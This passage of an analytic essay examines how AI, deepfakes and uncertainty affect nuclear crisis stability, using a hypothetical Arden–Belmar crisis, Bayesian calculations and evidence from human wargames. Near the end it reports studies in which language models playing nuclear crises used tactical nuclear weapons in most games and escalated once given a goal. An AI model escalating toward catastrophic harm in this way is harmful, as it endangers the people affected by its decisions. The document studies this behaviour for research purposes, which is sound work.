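The forger could also be a third party. In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two others into fighting while staying out of the war itself. During the Cold War, the main fear of this kind was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which never happened. The Modern War Institute notes that many people consider catalytic war unlikely because terrorists would struggle to obtain a nuclear weapon. But a third party with a convincing forgery could start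 a war without one, by making two nuclear powers each believe that the other was about to attack.

In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a veiled nuclear threat, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. The two countries were not close to war, and the denial was enough to correct the mistake.

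The Modern War Institute describes three fictional scenarios in which a third party does more damage. In one, a non-state group deceives two states at once, so that each blames the other. One state strikes preemptively, and the other sees the strike as unprovoked aggression.

In another scenario, a third party floods social media and crowdsourcing platforms with false satellite images and location data that show a state's mobile launchers moving suspiciously. The state's rival cannot confidently verify the material and is under pressure from its military to respond, so it attacks.

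In the remaining scenario, a third state hires hackers to make a deepfake of one country's commanders planning a preemptive strike on a rival, and to leak it into the rival's AI-assisted intelligence system. The rival attacks. The first country had not planned a strike, but it quickly escalates because it fears losing its leaders and the advantage of moving first.

The least convincing step in each case is that a state goes to war over material it has not confirmed. The Modern War Institute acknowledges that its second scenario could end differently if software exposed the forgery or the accused state reassured its rival through diplomatic channels. Either is more likely when relations are calm, so a third party has a better chance of turning an existing crisis into a war than of creating a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars can draw in great powers on opposing sides.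 The losing side in such a war would have an obvious motive to forge evidence that might bring a powerful ally to its aid.

### What a doubtful report is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows how fakes change the value of a warning. Suppose there is a 1% chance on any given night that Belmar is about to attack, and a report like the video appears before 90% of real attacks. The chance of an attack once the report has arrived also depends on how often the same report appears on quiet nights, when no attack is coming:

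chance after the report = (0.9 × prior) / [0.9 × prior + false-report rate × (1 − prior)]

If the prior, the probability given to an attack before seeing the report, is 1%, then an attack is coming on 100 out of 10,000 nights. The report appears on 90 of those. If it also appears on 1% of the 9,900 quiet nights, there are 99 false reports, and 90 of the 189 reports, or 48%, are true. If easily made forgeries raise the false-report rate to 20%, there are 1,980 false reports, and only about 4% of all reports are true.

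| Chance of attack before the report | Share of quiet nights with the same report | Chance of attack after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 1% | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 53% |

A leader who does not realize how common forgeries have become will put the chance of attack at 48% when it is really 4%, and may act on a fake. A leader who knows how common they are will rightly give the report little weight. But the report still precedes nine out of ten real attacks, so this leader will probably ignore a true warning. Widespread forgery can therefore cause a state to miss an attack even if everyone there reasons well.

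Doubt about the report offers less protection in a crisis. If tension has already raised the chance of attack to 20%, the same suspect report raises it to 53%. This case is closer to Arden's situation, because Arden's video arrived a week into a dispute, when both sides' forces were on alert.

The calculation assumes that fakes are equally common in calm and tense periods, but forgers can choose when to release them. If the report appeared on 60% of tense nights without an attack, it would raise the estimated chance of an attack only from 20% to 27%. An attacker could exploit this by sending Arden forged launch orders for weeks, so that the genuine one looked like another fake.

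Reassurance loses value in the same way. Suppose Arden puts the chance of attack at 53%, and Belmar sends live video of its launchers in their garrisons. If a peaceful Belmar would send it 90% of the time, and a Belmar about to attack could stage it only 10% of the time, Arden's estimate falls to 11%. If AI lets a Belmar about to attack fake the video 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to 50%. Authenticating the message would prove that Belmar sent the video, but not that it was real.

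### The objection from independent sensors

The strongest objection is that nuclear warning depends on several independent sensors, not on online video. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and radars track missiles in flight, so a forger would have to fool both at once. Lin considers AI only marginally useful for missile warning because physics limits what such systems can do. Physics limits a forger too. If the video supposedly shows an attack already under way, and Arden's satellites, which detect 99% of real attacks, show nothing, Arden's estimate falls from 53% to about 1%.

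In November 1979, a recorded exercise scenario went out by mistake as a real missile warning, and American air-defence aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the error in under six minutes, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

Satellites and radar can counter a false claim that missiles are in the air, but Arden's video shows a launch order, and they cannot detect a launch that has not happened yet. States strike preemptively, disperse their forces or raise their alert because of what they think an enemy is about to do. Radar cannot detect an adversary's intentions, and Lin doubts that AI will make anyone more confident in judging them.

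Proponents of the deception view can also reply that false content affects how people interpret ambiguous sensor data. Dumbacher gives the example of a leader who, after watching a deepfake, mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. Suppose Arden's satellite images show Belmar's launchers leaving their garrisons, which happens before 90% of attacks but also on 30% of tense nights without one. If Arden initially puts the chance of an attack at 20%, the images raise its estimate to 43%. If the suspect video has already raised the estimate to 53%, the same images raise it to 77%, even though the forger did not tamper with the satellite.

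Using several sources is a safeguard only if they are independent. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which an AI assistant summarizes a fictional missile strike from an exercise. A second assistant turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. The exercise label is lost in the process, so an officer receives three consistent documents about an event that never happened. In the calm conditions of the earlier example, one suspect report raises the chance of attack from 1% to 4%, but three independent ones would raise it to 48%. An officer who mistakes three copies of one story for independent sources will therefore estimate the chance at 48% instead of 4%.

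Lin argues that AI cannot recognize a "test tape" as a test, because that takes knowledge from outside the nuclear command system. Officials therefore have to look outside that system for confirmation. Dumbacher expects them to check sources that include social media and foreign news, where forgeries are easiest to plant.

In a late 2025 experiment, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, inserted fabricated material into a NATO planning scenario. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, experienced planners repeatedly ignored accurate reports in favour of one fake news video, and ordered military action because of it. The account comes from the company, which has an interest in the result. The scenario was also set in a fictional region and did not test a nuclear warning, which planners could check against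 satellites and radar.

A state that can safely wait is better protected against these dangers. Dumbacher notes that American policy allows the president to delay a decision until after an enemy nuclear weapon has struck. She argues that accuracy should come before speed because the United States would still be able to retaliate. Arden cannot wait as long if it thinks Belmar has found its launchers. Under the losses assumed for Arden earlier, and with a 53% chance of attack, striking first has a lower expected loss than waiting if Arden thinks it more than about 56% likely that Belmar has found them. The video and the intelligence report could together justify a strike, though neither would alone.

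## The view that uncertainty restrains leaders and overconfidence is the greater danger

Arden's president now has two alarming reports and an argument for firing. Scholars who think uncertainty restrains leaders would point to how much else the president does not know. Belmar may notice the preparations, and it may be reading Arden's orders. Arden may also be wrong about where Belmar keeps its missiles. These doubts give the president good reason to wait, because a failed first strike would start the war the president hoped to avoid.

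Doubt also affects the state with the better AI. Horowitz argues that an attacker trying to destroy mobile launchers has to track them all at once and hit them before they move, while the enemy works to hide them. So much could go wrong that the attacker "is likely to think twice". Suppose Belmar is 95% sure of destroying each of Arden's 50 launchers. If the chances are independent, Belmar has only about an 8% chance of destroying all 50, and it should expect two or three to survive. That may deter Belmar, unless its missile defences can stop the few missiles left.

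Horowitz also thinks that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that states will act against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation, so they dislike arrangements that limit their options. Officers want systems that work, and they distrust software they cannot validate. These are reasons to expect states to be cautious about building AI into nuclear forces, but they do not guarantee caution in a crisis.

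### Misplaced certainty

Fearon traced war to states' lack of knowledge about each other, which persists because they cannot credibly share what they know. In *Knowing the unknown unknowns*, Mitzen and Schweller (2011) argued that misplaced certainty, or unwarranted confidence in what one knows or can do, is more likely than doubt to start wars. Fearon's example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan fits their account at least as well as his, because Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, but they lost.

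AI Frontiers describes the same error in 1914, when leaders hurried into war because they believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. In fact, the new technology favoured the defender. Many people now believe that AI favours whoever strikes first, and a leader who thought a rival's military AI was far behind "might feel invincible".

Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that certainty can also keep the peace when the evidence justifies it, because two states that agree on who would win can find a settlement, as Fearon's theory implies. Certainty becomes dangerous when leaders and advisers treat their information as more precise than it is. Schub expects this to happen most often when the people who run diplomacy have no part in the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. He reports supporting evidence from declassified documents on American crises during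 the Cold War. Belmar would meet the first condition if only intelligence officers and targeting staff saw the output of its tracking software.

There is good evidence that security officials are too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 estimates by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements about world affairs, estimating the chance that each was true. When they put the chance at 90%, the statements were true only 57% of the time. If they had made every judgment with less certainty, 96% of the officials would have scored better.

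An error of that size could change a decision to attack. In the attacker's calculation described earlier, retaliation is a loss of 100 and the attack a loss of 10, so a state that believes it has a 90% chance of disarming its enemy will attack if the prize is worth more than about 22. If the real chance is 57%, the prize must be worth more than about 93 to justify the attack.

The officials were answering survey questions, though, and would presumably take more care over a real attack. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence office found that its analysts were underconfident. But the survey is a better guide to judgments made without time for careful analysis. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

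The survey also creates a difficulty for the restraint view, because a fearful state can be overconfident too. Officials were worse at recognizing false statements than true ones. The statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, a smaller error than the one at 90%. People with this bias could be too sure that Belmar has found Arden's launchers. In the original calculation, with a 50% chance of attack, striking first was the better choice once the chance of exposure passed 64%. If an adviser told the president that the chance of exposure was 90% when the evidence supported only 57%, Arden would strike when it should have waited. In *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera names false pessimism about a state's ability to defend itself as a cause of war, alongside false optimism about winning.

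Leaders may also stop doubting once they have made a decision. *The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney, 2011) argues that people become closed-minded and optimistic after deciding, and overrate their control over events. A president who hesitated for a week before ordering a strike might then stop looking for reasons to call it off.

### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz offers a model of when people are likely to trust AI too much. It tracks over time the gap between how well a technology works and how well people think it works.

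In the early period, people overestimate the technology and are prone to automation bias, accepting a machine's judgment where they should have used their own. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft after trusting a system that misidentified them. In experiments that Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its bad advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A military might rely on unproven software to detect missile launches, or take chances in a crisis because it believed AI had given it a surveillance advantage.

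Disappointment or accidents can then produce what Horowitz calls a trust gap, in which people think a technology is worse than it is, even as it improves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals kept using muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready for use. With AI, officers may ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. A small trust gap may still be useful, since an officer who slightly distrusts a good warning system will check its reports.

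The last period is calibration, when experience brings beliefs into line with how well the technology works. Training can speed this up. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, so a president could overestimate a system that its military operators judge accurately. Horowitz describes the model as notional, and some technologies never go through a period of hype. The model gives no dates for AI, and different military uses may reach calibration years apart.

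Horowitz thinks a state's confidence in its second-strike forces affects how much risk it takes with AI more than its position in this cycle does. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable system. He suggests this is one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has explored uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation more tempting still. He calls this a question for future evidence, and Russia's interest could have other causes.

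### Misjudging a rival's AI

Horowitz's model is about the people who use a technology, but we can also apply it to beliefs about a rival's technology. Belmar can test its tracking software in exercises and count how often it loses track of a launcher. Arden has to judge the same software from budgets, boasts and stolen documents, so its beliefs may take much longer to become accurate.

The worst case is probably that both sides overrate the software. Belmar is tempted to rely on it, and Arden fears that Belmar will. Even if Belmar later discovers that the software works badly, Arden may still put its forces on alert against an attack that Belmar no longer thinks it can carry out. Belmar could reveal the software's failures, but it would lose a bargaining advantage, and Arden might suspect a trick.

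If the software works and both sides underrate it, their mistake may keep the crisis calm. Van Evera notes that states that are insecure without knowing it may refrain from wars they would otherwise start. The calm could end as soon as Arden learned how well the software works. Accurate beliefs don't guarantee safety either, because Arden has good reason to be afraid if Belmar really can find every launcher.

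### Geist on hiding and deceiving

Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that a rival's AI could frighten a state even if it did not work. In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), Geist gives reasons to think that it often won't work. He argues that AI may be more useful for deceiving an enemy than for finding its weapons, so it could have a huge effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

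American commanders have expected the opposite since the 1991 Gulf War. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that early in the 21st century it would be possible to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains why Geist believes that computers cannot be relied on to do this. Some of the data will be wrong, and some will be planted. An analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing to decide which reports to ignore, and any further data used to build that theory may also be false. Geist said in an interview for KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters ...* (2023) that a bigger computer cannot make up for knowledge you don't have.

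His other reason comes from theoretical computer science. Suppose Belmar's sensors report 30 vehicles, and each could be a launcher or a decoy. There are more than a billion ways to sort them, and every extra vehicle doubles the number. Launchers travel with escorts and share radio networks, so a conclusion about one vehicle affects the rest, and software can't judge them one by one. More sensors would rule out some possibilities but also require more computing, and Geist argues that the need for computing power grows faster than anyone can supply it.

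Lin, who admires the book, points out that this result holds only for the hardest cases. Real battlefields may usually be easier, and an approximate answer can take far less computing than a perfect one. Such an answer could help an army looking for tanks, but it is less useful to a state planning to disarm a nuclear rival, because missiles from a few missed launchers could destroy the attacker's cities.

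Lin finds Geist's point about countermeasures vitally important. As Belmar improved its surveillance, Arden would develop ways to evade it. Arden knows its own launchers better than Belmar does, and can run simulated attacks to learn which tricks work. Similarly, when radar made bombers visible, air forces began to jam it and fly low.

In a review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) says Geist's "fog-of-war machines" could include forged images, imitation radio signals and physical objects designed to fool image-recognition software. Even simple decoys would help the defender. Under the RAND estimate of three large submarine-launched warheads per launcher, Belmar needs 150 warheads for Arden's 50 launchers. If Arden adds 150 convincing decoys, Belmar needs 600. With only 150, it could cover a quarter of the targets and should expect to hit 12 or 13 real launchers.

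Whether deception steadies a crisis depends partly on what it hides. If Belmar cannot tell launchers from decoys, it has less reason to strike first, and Arden has less reason to fear that it will. But Geist expects states to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness" more generally, and a state that blinds its rival's sensors may also prevent the rival from seeing that no attack is coming. Lonergan notes that deterrence is more likely to fail when states lack information or misperceive each other, and that AI would help if it let them judge each other's intentions better. It is hard to hide where launchers are without also hiding what they are doing, and a column of decoys leaving a garrison looks much like the start of a launch.

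Concealment also deters Belmar only if Belmar knows it might be fooled. If its software labels the decoys as launchers and its commanders trust the labels, they may attack. Arden's real launchers would survive to fire back, but the deception would not have prevented the war. Geist himself told KBIA that deception is the development to worry about most. He thought faking a nuclear attack remained difficult, though, and described his outlook as tempered optimism.

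### When exposure also makes striking first worse

In the earlier calculation, where fear of exposure made Arden readier to strike, Arden's loss from striking first was fixed at 80 whatever Belmar knew. A defender of the restraint view can reject that assumption. If Belmar found the launchers by reading Arden's messages, it may also be able to block or alter Arden's launch orders. In that case, some of Arden's missiles would never leave the ground, and Belmar would reply with most of its force intact.

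If exposure adds 110 to the loss from striking first, just as it does to the loss from being attacked, the expected loss from striking is 80 + 110*q*, where *q* is still Arden's estimate of the chance that Belmar has found its launchers. Striking first then has the lower expected loss only if the chance of attack exceeds (80 + 110*q*)/(90 + 110*q*).

| Arden's belief that Belmar has found its launchers (*q*) | Threshold if exposure harms only waiting | Threshold if exposure adds 110 to both losses |
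|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 93% |
| 1 | 40% | 95% |

With this one change, growing fear of exposure makes Arden slightly less willing to strike. The direction of the effect depends on whether exposure raises the loss from being attacked by a larger proportion than the loss from striking first. Certain exposure raises the loss from being attacked from 90 to 200. If it also raises the loss from striking first by the same proportion, an increase of about 98, the threshold stays at 89%. A smaller increase lowers the threshold, and a larger one raises it.

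Arden's decision therefore depends heavily on what it thinks Belmar has learned. If Belmar has satellite pictures of Arden's launchers, Arden has a reason to fire before it loses them. Evidence that Belmar has broken into Arden's command network also makes firing look less reliable, and a president who doubts that the orders will get through may prefer to wait. Belmar could easily have both the pictures and access to the network, and Arden would have to guess which mattered more.

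### Where the restraint view is weakest

A president who holds back in one crisis may still make the next one more dangerous. If Arden doubts that its orders will reach the launchers, it has another reason to delegate launch authority in advance or automate retaliation. Researchers have observed how 580 players dealt with vulnerabilities of this kind in a wargame. Horowitz accepts that fear of a very fast war could also encourage predelegation. He adds that states less secure in their ability to retaliate may be less willing to promise human control over launches, because automatic retaliation could seem worth the risk. Counting only the wars that doubt prevents would miss these changes in launch policy, which can last for decades after the crisis that prompted them.

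Uncertainty can also lead to an attack when neither side is overconfident. Monteiro and Debs show in *Known Unknowns* that when states can see each other's military investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters any attempt to shift the balance of power quickly, and peace holds. A state that can hide an investment may be tempted to finish the project in secret and then present its rival with the result. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the project exists. AI is easier to hide than most weapons because improved software leaves little for a rival to see.

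The restraining effect weakens as war starts to seem unavoidable. During the Cold War, the political scientist Robert Jervis warned that leaders in the final stages of a deep conflict might see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the damage. If Arden's president put the chance of attack at 97%, striking first would have the lower expected loss in every row of the table, even under the assumption that favours restraint.

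Overconfidence and fear can also reinforce each other. If Belmar's leaders trust their tracking software too much, they may make harsher demands and move missiles closer to Arden. Even if Arden doubts that the software works, it can be frightened by this behavior if it thinks Belmar's leaders might act on their confidence. Arden's fear could then lead it to fire first, even though Belmar's overconfidence started the crisis.

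A government can be both fearful and overconfident. Fear can give it a motive for a war that it would consider too damaging to fight if it weren't overconfident. RSIS's *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023) notes that fear is widespread in peacetime, while overconfidence is common on the eve of war. It cites Russia, which feared for its security and expected a quick victory when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

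## How people in crisis wargames respond to doubt

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so much of the evidence about how leaders might behave when close to one comes from wargames, in which people play out an invented crisis. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to compare three predictions. A state that fears an enemy can disable its nuclear forces might fire first, it might hold back, or the danger might instead come from a state confident that it can disable the enemy's forces.

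The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, though only 16% called themselves nuclear experts. Each team of four to six divided up national cabinet posts, such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser.

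Each team governed a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares the region its own and threatens to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the second, it invades Our State, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them preemptively. For each scenario, each team wrote a plan, choosing from a list of 16 actions, and the players then explained their choices in individual surveys.

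The teams differed only in whether they had a cyber exploit, a cyber vulnerability, both, or neither. An exploit is a tool for attacking a computer network through a flaw in it. Teams with the exploit could attack Other State's nuclear command and control, with a high probability of stopping it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with the vulnerability learned from an intelligence report that Other State held the same weapon against them, and that it was unclear how to repair the weakness. Few real cyber weapons would be this powerful. Schneider and colleagues chose an extreme case so that, if even these weapons had no effect in the game, they could conclude that cyber weapons matter little in such crises.

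### Nuclear use and nuclear alerts

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had an exploit.

| Group | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the second scenario, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit put their nuclear forces on alert. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

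Some of these percentages represent very few teams, since 9% of 115 is about ten. If the four groups were roughly equal in size, the chance that all of those teams would have had an exploit by luck is well under 1%, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is probably real. The gap between 21% and 11% is about three teams and could easily be luck, as could the differences in alert rates in the first scenario.

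Vulnerable teams never used nuclear weapons, but teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability didn't either, so the vulnerability did not lower the observed rate. In a group of about 29 teams, a true rate of 10% would still produce no nuclear use about one time in twenty. The game is good evidence that fear of a vulnerability does not cause a rush to use nuclear weapons, but a smaller increase in risk could have gone unnoticed.

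The evidence that a vulnerability encourages restraint therefore comes mostly from the players' own accounts. Among those whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work. Only one vulnerable team had a majority who said the vulnerability pushed them towards nuclear use, and that team also had an exploit. But people often explain their own decisions badly, and these players had other reasons to hold back, since players across the game wanted to avoid nuclear war. One reported that the team had impeached its head of state for pushing to use the arsenal.

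### Confidence, and fear with a weapon to hand

Teams were far more willing to attack Other State's nuclear command system than to fire nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign in their written plans, 39 relied on a cyberattack against nuclear command, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids.

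Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. That is only partly fair, because they had told the teams that the exploit would probably work. Teams that went beyond their briefing are better evidence of overconfidence. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario, with no information about whether it would work. Some vulnerable teams planned to patch the flaw, although nobody had told them where it was. Players responded to the same cautious wording by trusting their own weapon and playing down the enemy's.

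Fear also contributed to these attacks. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability reasoned that its own command system was probably compromised, so it should attack Other State's to buy time. In the first scenario, the vulnerability seems to have made such teams more cautious, since they used the exploit only about half as often as teams without a vulnerability. That caution had disappeared by the second scenario. These results support the view that fear pushes states to act early more than the figures for nuclear use do, because frightened players did not fire nuclear weapons, but many of those who had an exploit used it.

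The players often chose the exploit because they thought a covert attack was less likely to escalate the crisis. Other State's leaders might not have agreed, because if their launch system failed during an invasion, they would have good reason to expect a nuclear strike.

Other teams hoped to deter Other State from using its exploit by loosening control over their own weapons. One authorized lower commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its command system, and planned to tell Other State so. Under that order, a hacker could start a nuclear war, and a fault that looked like hacking might too. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate automatically if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These teams showed restraint during the crisis but raised the risk of accidental war.

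### Blocked orders and exposed launchers

In the game, Other State could stop Our State from launching its missiles but had not found them. As the earlier calculation showed, the fear of being unable to launch and the fear of having missiles found can push a president in opposite directions. We can therefore infer little from the players' restraint about how Arden would respond to a report that Belmar's AI had located its launchers.

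The game also did not test doubt about whether the enemy's weapon existed, because the intelligence report presented it as a fact. The players could doubt how well it would work and how long it would last, whereas Arden's president does not know whether Belmar has found anything. The weapon was a cyber exploit, so applying the results to AI means assuming that people treat the two alike.

The teams had no live opponent. Other State never reacted to an alert, and the second scenario began the same way whatever a team had done in the first, so Schelling's spiral, in which each side's precautions make the other more likely to attack, could not develop. The two states were also equally strong, unlike a country that had fallen behind in AI and its rival. In surveys after the first scenario, most players thought unequal power would strengthen the case for a conventional attack.

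The game therefore supports the restraint view most strongly on nuclear first use and the dangers of confidence. It weakens the claim that fear leads directly to a nuclear strike, but not the claim that fear leads to other early moves. It has almost no bearing on fear of being duped, because the teams had no reason to suspect their briefings were false.

### How networks shape the danger

In a later work, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that the effects of a cyber threat depend on how a state builds its nuclear networks. She compares networks that run through a few central hubs with ones that have many small parts and several routes between them, and asks whether the same equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces.

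| | Few hubs, few routes | Many small parts, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Kept separate | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but costly and inefficient |

Building a nuclear system around a few separate hubs encourages a deliberate first strike because an attacker can be fairly sure what it is disabling. If conventional forces share the hubs, the attacker may hit the nuclear system while trying to win a conventional battle. Spreading the network out makes a disabling strike less likely, but the added complexity makes the system harder for operators to understand, and they may misread a fault in it.

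AI makes this choice harder. Modern warning systems have many sensors, so losing a few does little harm. But states increasingly send the data to central sites where AI can process it, and an attacker can target those sites. Schneider thinks it would be difficult to disable one for long. She worries more about an attacker altering the data, because operators who discovered even a small change might stop trusting any of the system's output. With forces on alert and launch authority already delegated, that confusion could lead to accidental nuclear use.

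This argument is the deception view applied to the warning system itself, and it is theoretical. Schneider notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, in past incidents and in the 2023 game. But the officers who dismissed past alarms could check them against other evidence they trusted. We don't know what they would have done if they had doubted all their evidence.

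### When the rival's AI is unknown

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) came closer to testing fear of a rival's AI in two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis in which the players' country defends an ally against a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew the rival had AI but not how the rival used it. The rival's scripted moves took the crisis from a diplomatic dispute to large conventional strikes.

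Players facing unknown AI and players who understood the rival's AI did not differ significantly in how they handled the early crisis or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the last round, however, the players facing unknown AI chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They argued for escalating to end the crisis, partly to make up for what they did not know. The players who understood the AI kept their strikes limited and tried to leave the rival a way out.

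There were signs of the same difference earlier. When the rival's AI was unknown, 60% of players' first moves were moderate, compared with 36% when it was known, and players used fewer mild signals. They wanted to probe what the rival could do. They also tried harder to reach the rival through diplomacy and increased surveillance, even though some feared the rival would respond to the surveillance by deploying forces. Arden might also increase surveillance to find out what Belmar knows, and Belmar could take it as preparation for a strike.

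The CSIS wargame is the best experimental support for the view that doubt about a rival's AI leads to escalation, but the result is fragile. CSIS made several comparisons among only 29 people, who discussed their decisions in groups and so did not act independently. The players who knew about the rival's AI also knew that it was about as good as their own, so they may have been calmer because the sides were equal, not because they had less doubt. Stronger conventional strikes are also much less severe than nuclear use, and CSIS found no difference in the perceived risk of nuclear use.

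The quality of a team's own AI seems to matter less. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts in 48 teams a crisis near Taiwan, where a US aircraft carrier faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. Some teams had a highly accurate AI weapon and others a less accurate one, but the difference had no significant effect on their decisions. But after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, teams responded differently depending on whether China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo. If that holds more widely, Arden's president may pay more attention to what Belmar seems to want than to how good Arden's own software is.

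Beliefs about what AI could do for a rival may still affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six RAND exercises about a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Participants who expected the first country to build it to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive American response, while those more worried about AI safety were more willing to seek an understanding with China. RAND gave everyone the same scenario, so people who were already hawkish may simply have found the idea of a first-mover advantage more convincing.

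### When the evidence is unreliable

Wargames offer less evidence about fear of being duped. A report on games about cyberattacks, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), describes a case in which one private security firm blamed the Russian government and another blamed activist hackers. Players responded more slowly and tentatively the less certain they were that a government was responsible. But the attack was so severe that some were willing to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating without being sure.

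That pattern partly supports the restraint view. But the players were responding to damage that had already happened, so they lost relatively little by waiting. Someone who has to judge whether missiles are about to arrive may find it much harder to wait.

Players also seem to trust machines less than writers on automation bias would expect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), a study of AI in nuclear command, found that participants heavily discounted information from AI decision-support tools. This looks more like Horowitz's trust gap than automation bias. Participants knew the study was about the risks of AI, which may have made them more suspicious than people who work with such tools every day.

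### Games played by language models

AI models have also played both sides of nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and told only that player that it was an accident. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not people, because the models learned from a literature that covers threats and resolve far more than backing down.

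The results may also depend heavily on the rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that their models avoided war until the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. That side then escalated to nuclear use. The study had only a few runs and could not isolate the cause. Lamparth and colleagues found that older models played much the same way whether the simulated team consisted of pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", which makes those models poor substitutes for a frightened president.

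### An experiment that would settle more of the question

A better experiment would separate factors that earlier games mixed together. Two live teams would play Arden and Belmar over several rounds, so that each could misread the other's precautions. Some Arden teams would know that Belmar's AI had found nothing, some would know that it had succeeded, and the rest would have a credible report that they could not confirm. In each group, the issue would be the location of Arden's launchers for half the teams and access to its launch orders for the other half. The two countries' weapons would be the same in every game.

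Before each decision, the players would privately estimate how likely Belmar was to have succeeded and how likely it was to attack. Researchers could then see whether fear changed players' beliefs or only their actions. The researchers would record dispersal, alerts, cyberattacks and predelegation as well as nuclear use. If fear of being scooped drives escalation, Arden teams with the unconfirmed report should take more of these steps than teams that know they are safe, especially when the report concerns their launchers. If doubt restrains players, those teams should take fewer, and the most dangerous moves should come from Belmar teams that trust their software too much.

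Researchers would need a separate comparison to test the fear of being duped. Every Arden team would receive the video of the launch order, but it would be genuine in only half of the games. Some teams would know that forgeries were rare, and others that they were common. Researchers would count both attacks on a peaceful Belmar and failures to respond to a real threat. They would also need to let Belmar send reassurances and see whether Arden believed them. If the deception view is right, games where forgeries are common should end more often in a war that neither team wanted.

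Such an experiment would need about 210 games in each group, nearly twice as many as the 2023 study played in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as that between 21% and 11%. About 42 games per group would be enough if researchers looked at more common actions and expected a larger difference, such as 30% of teams dispersing their launchers in one group and 60% in another.

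AI could reduce the cost by playing Belmar. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game in which NATO defence attachés played five turns against an AI version of Russia, with both sides working from incomplete information. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress faced an AI agent playing Beijing. League and Dawson's results suggest that researchers would have to give the AI the same goals in every game, and should run some games with human opponents to check that the AI did not distort the results.

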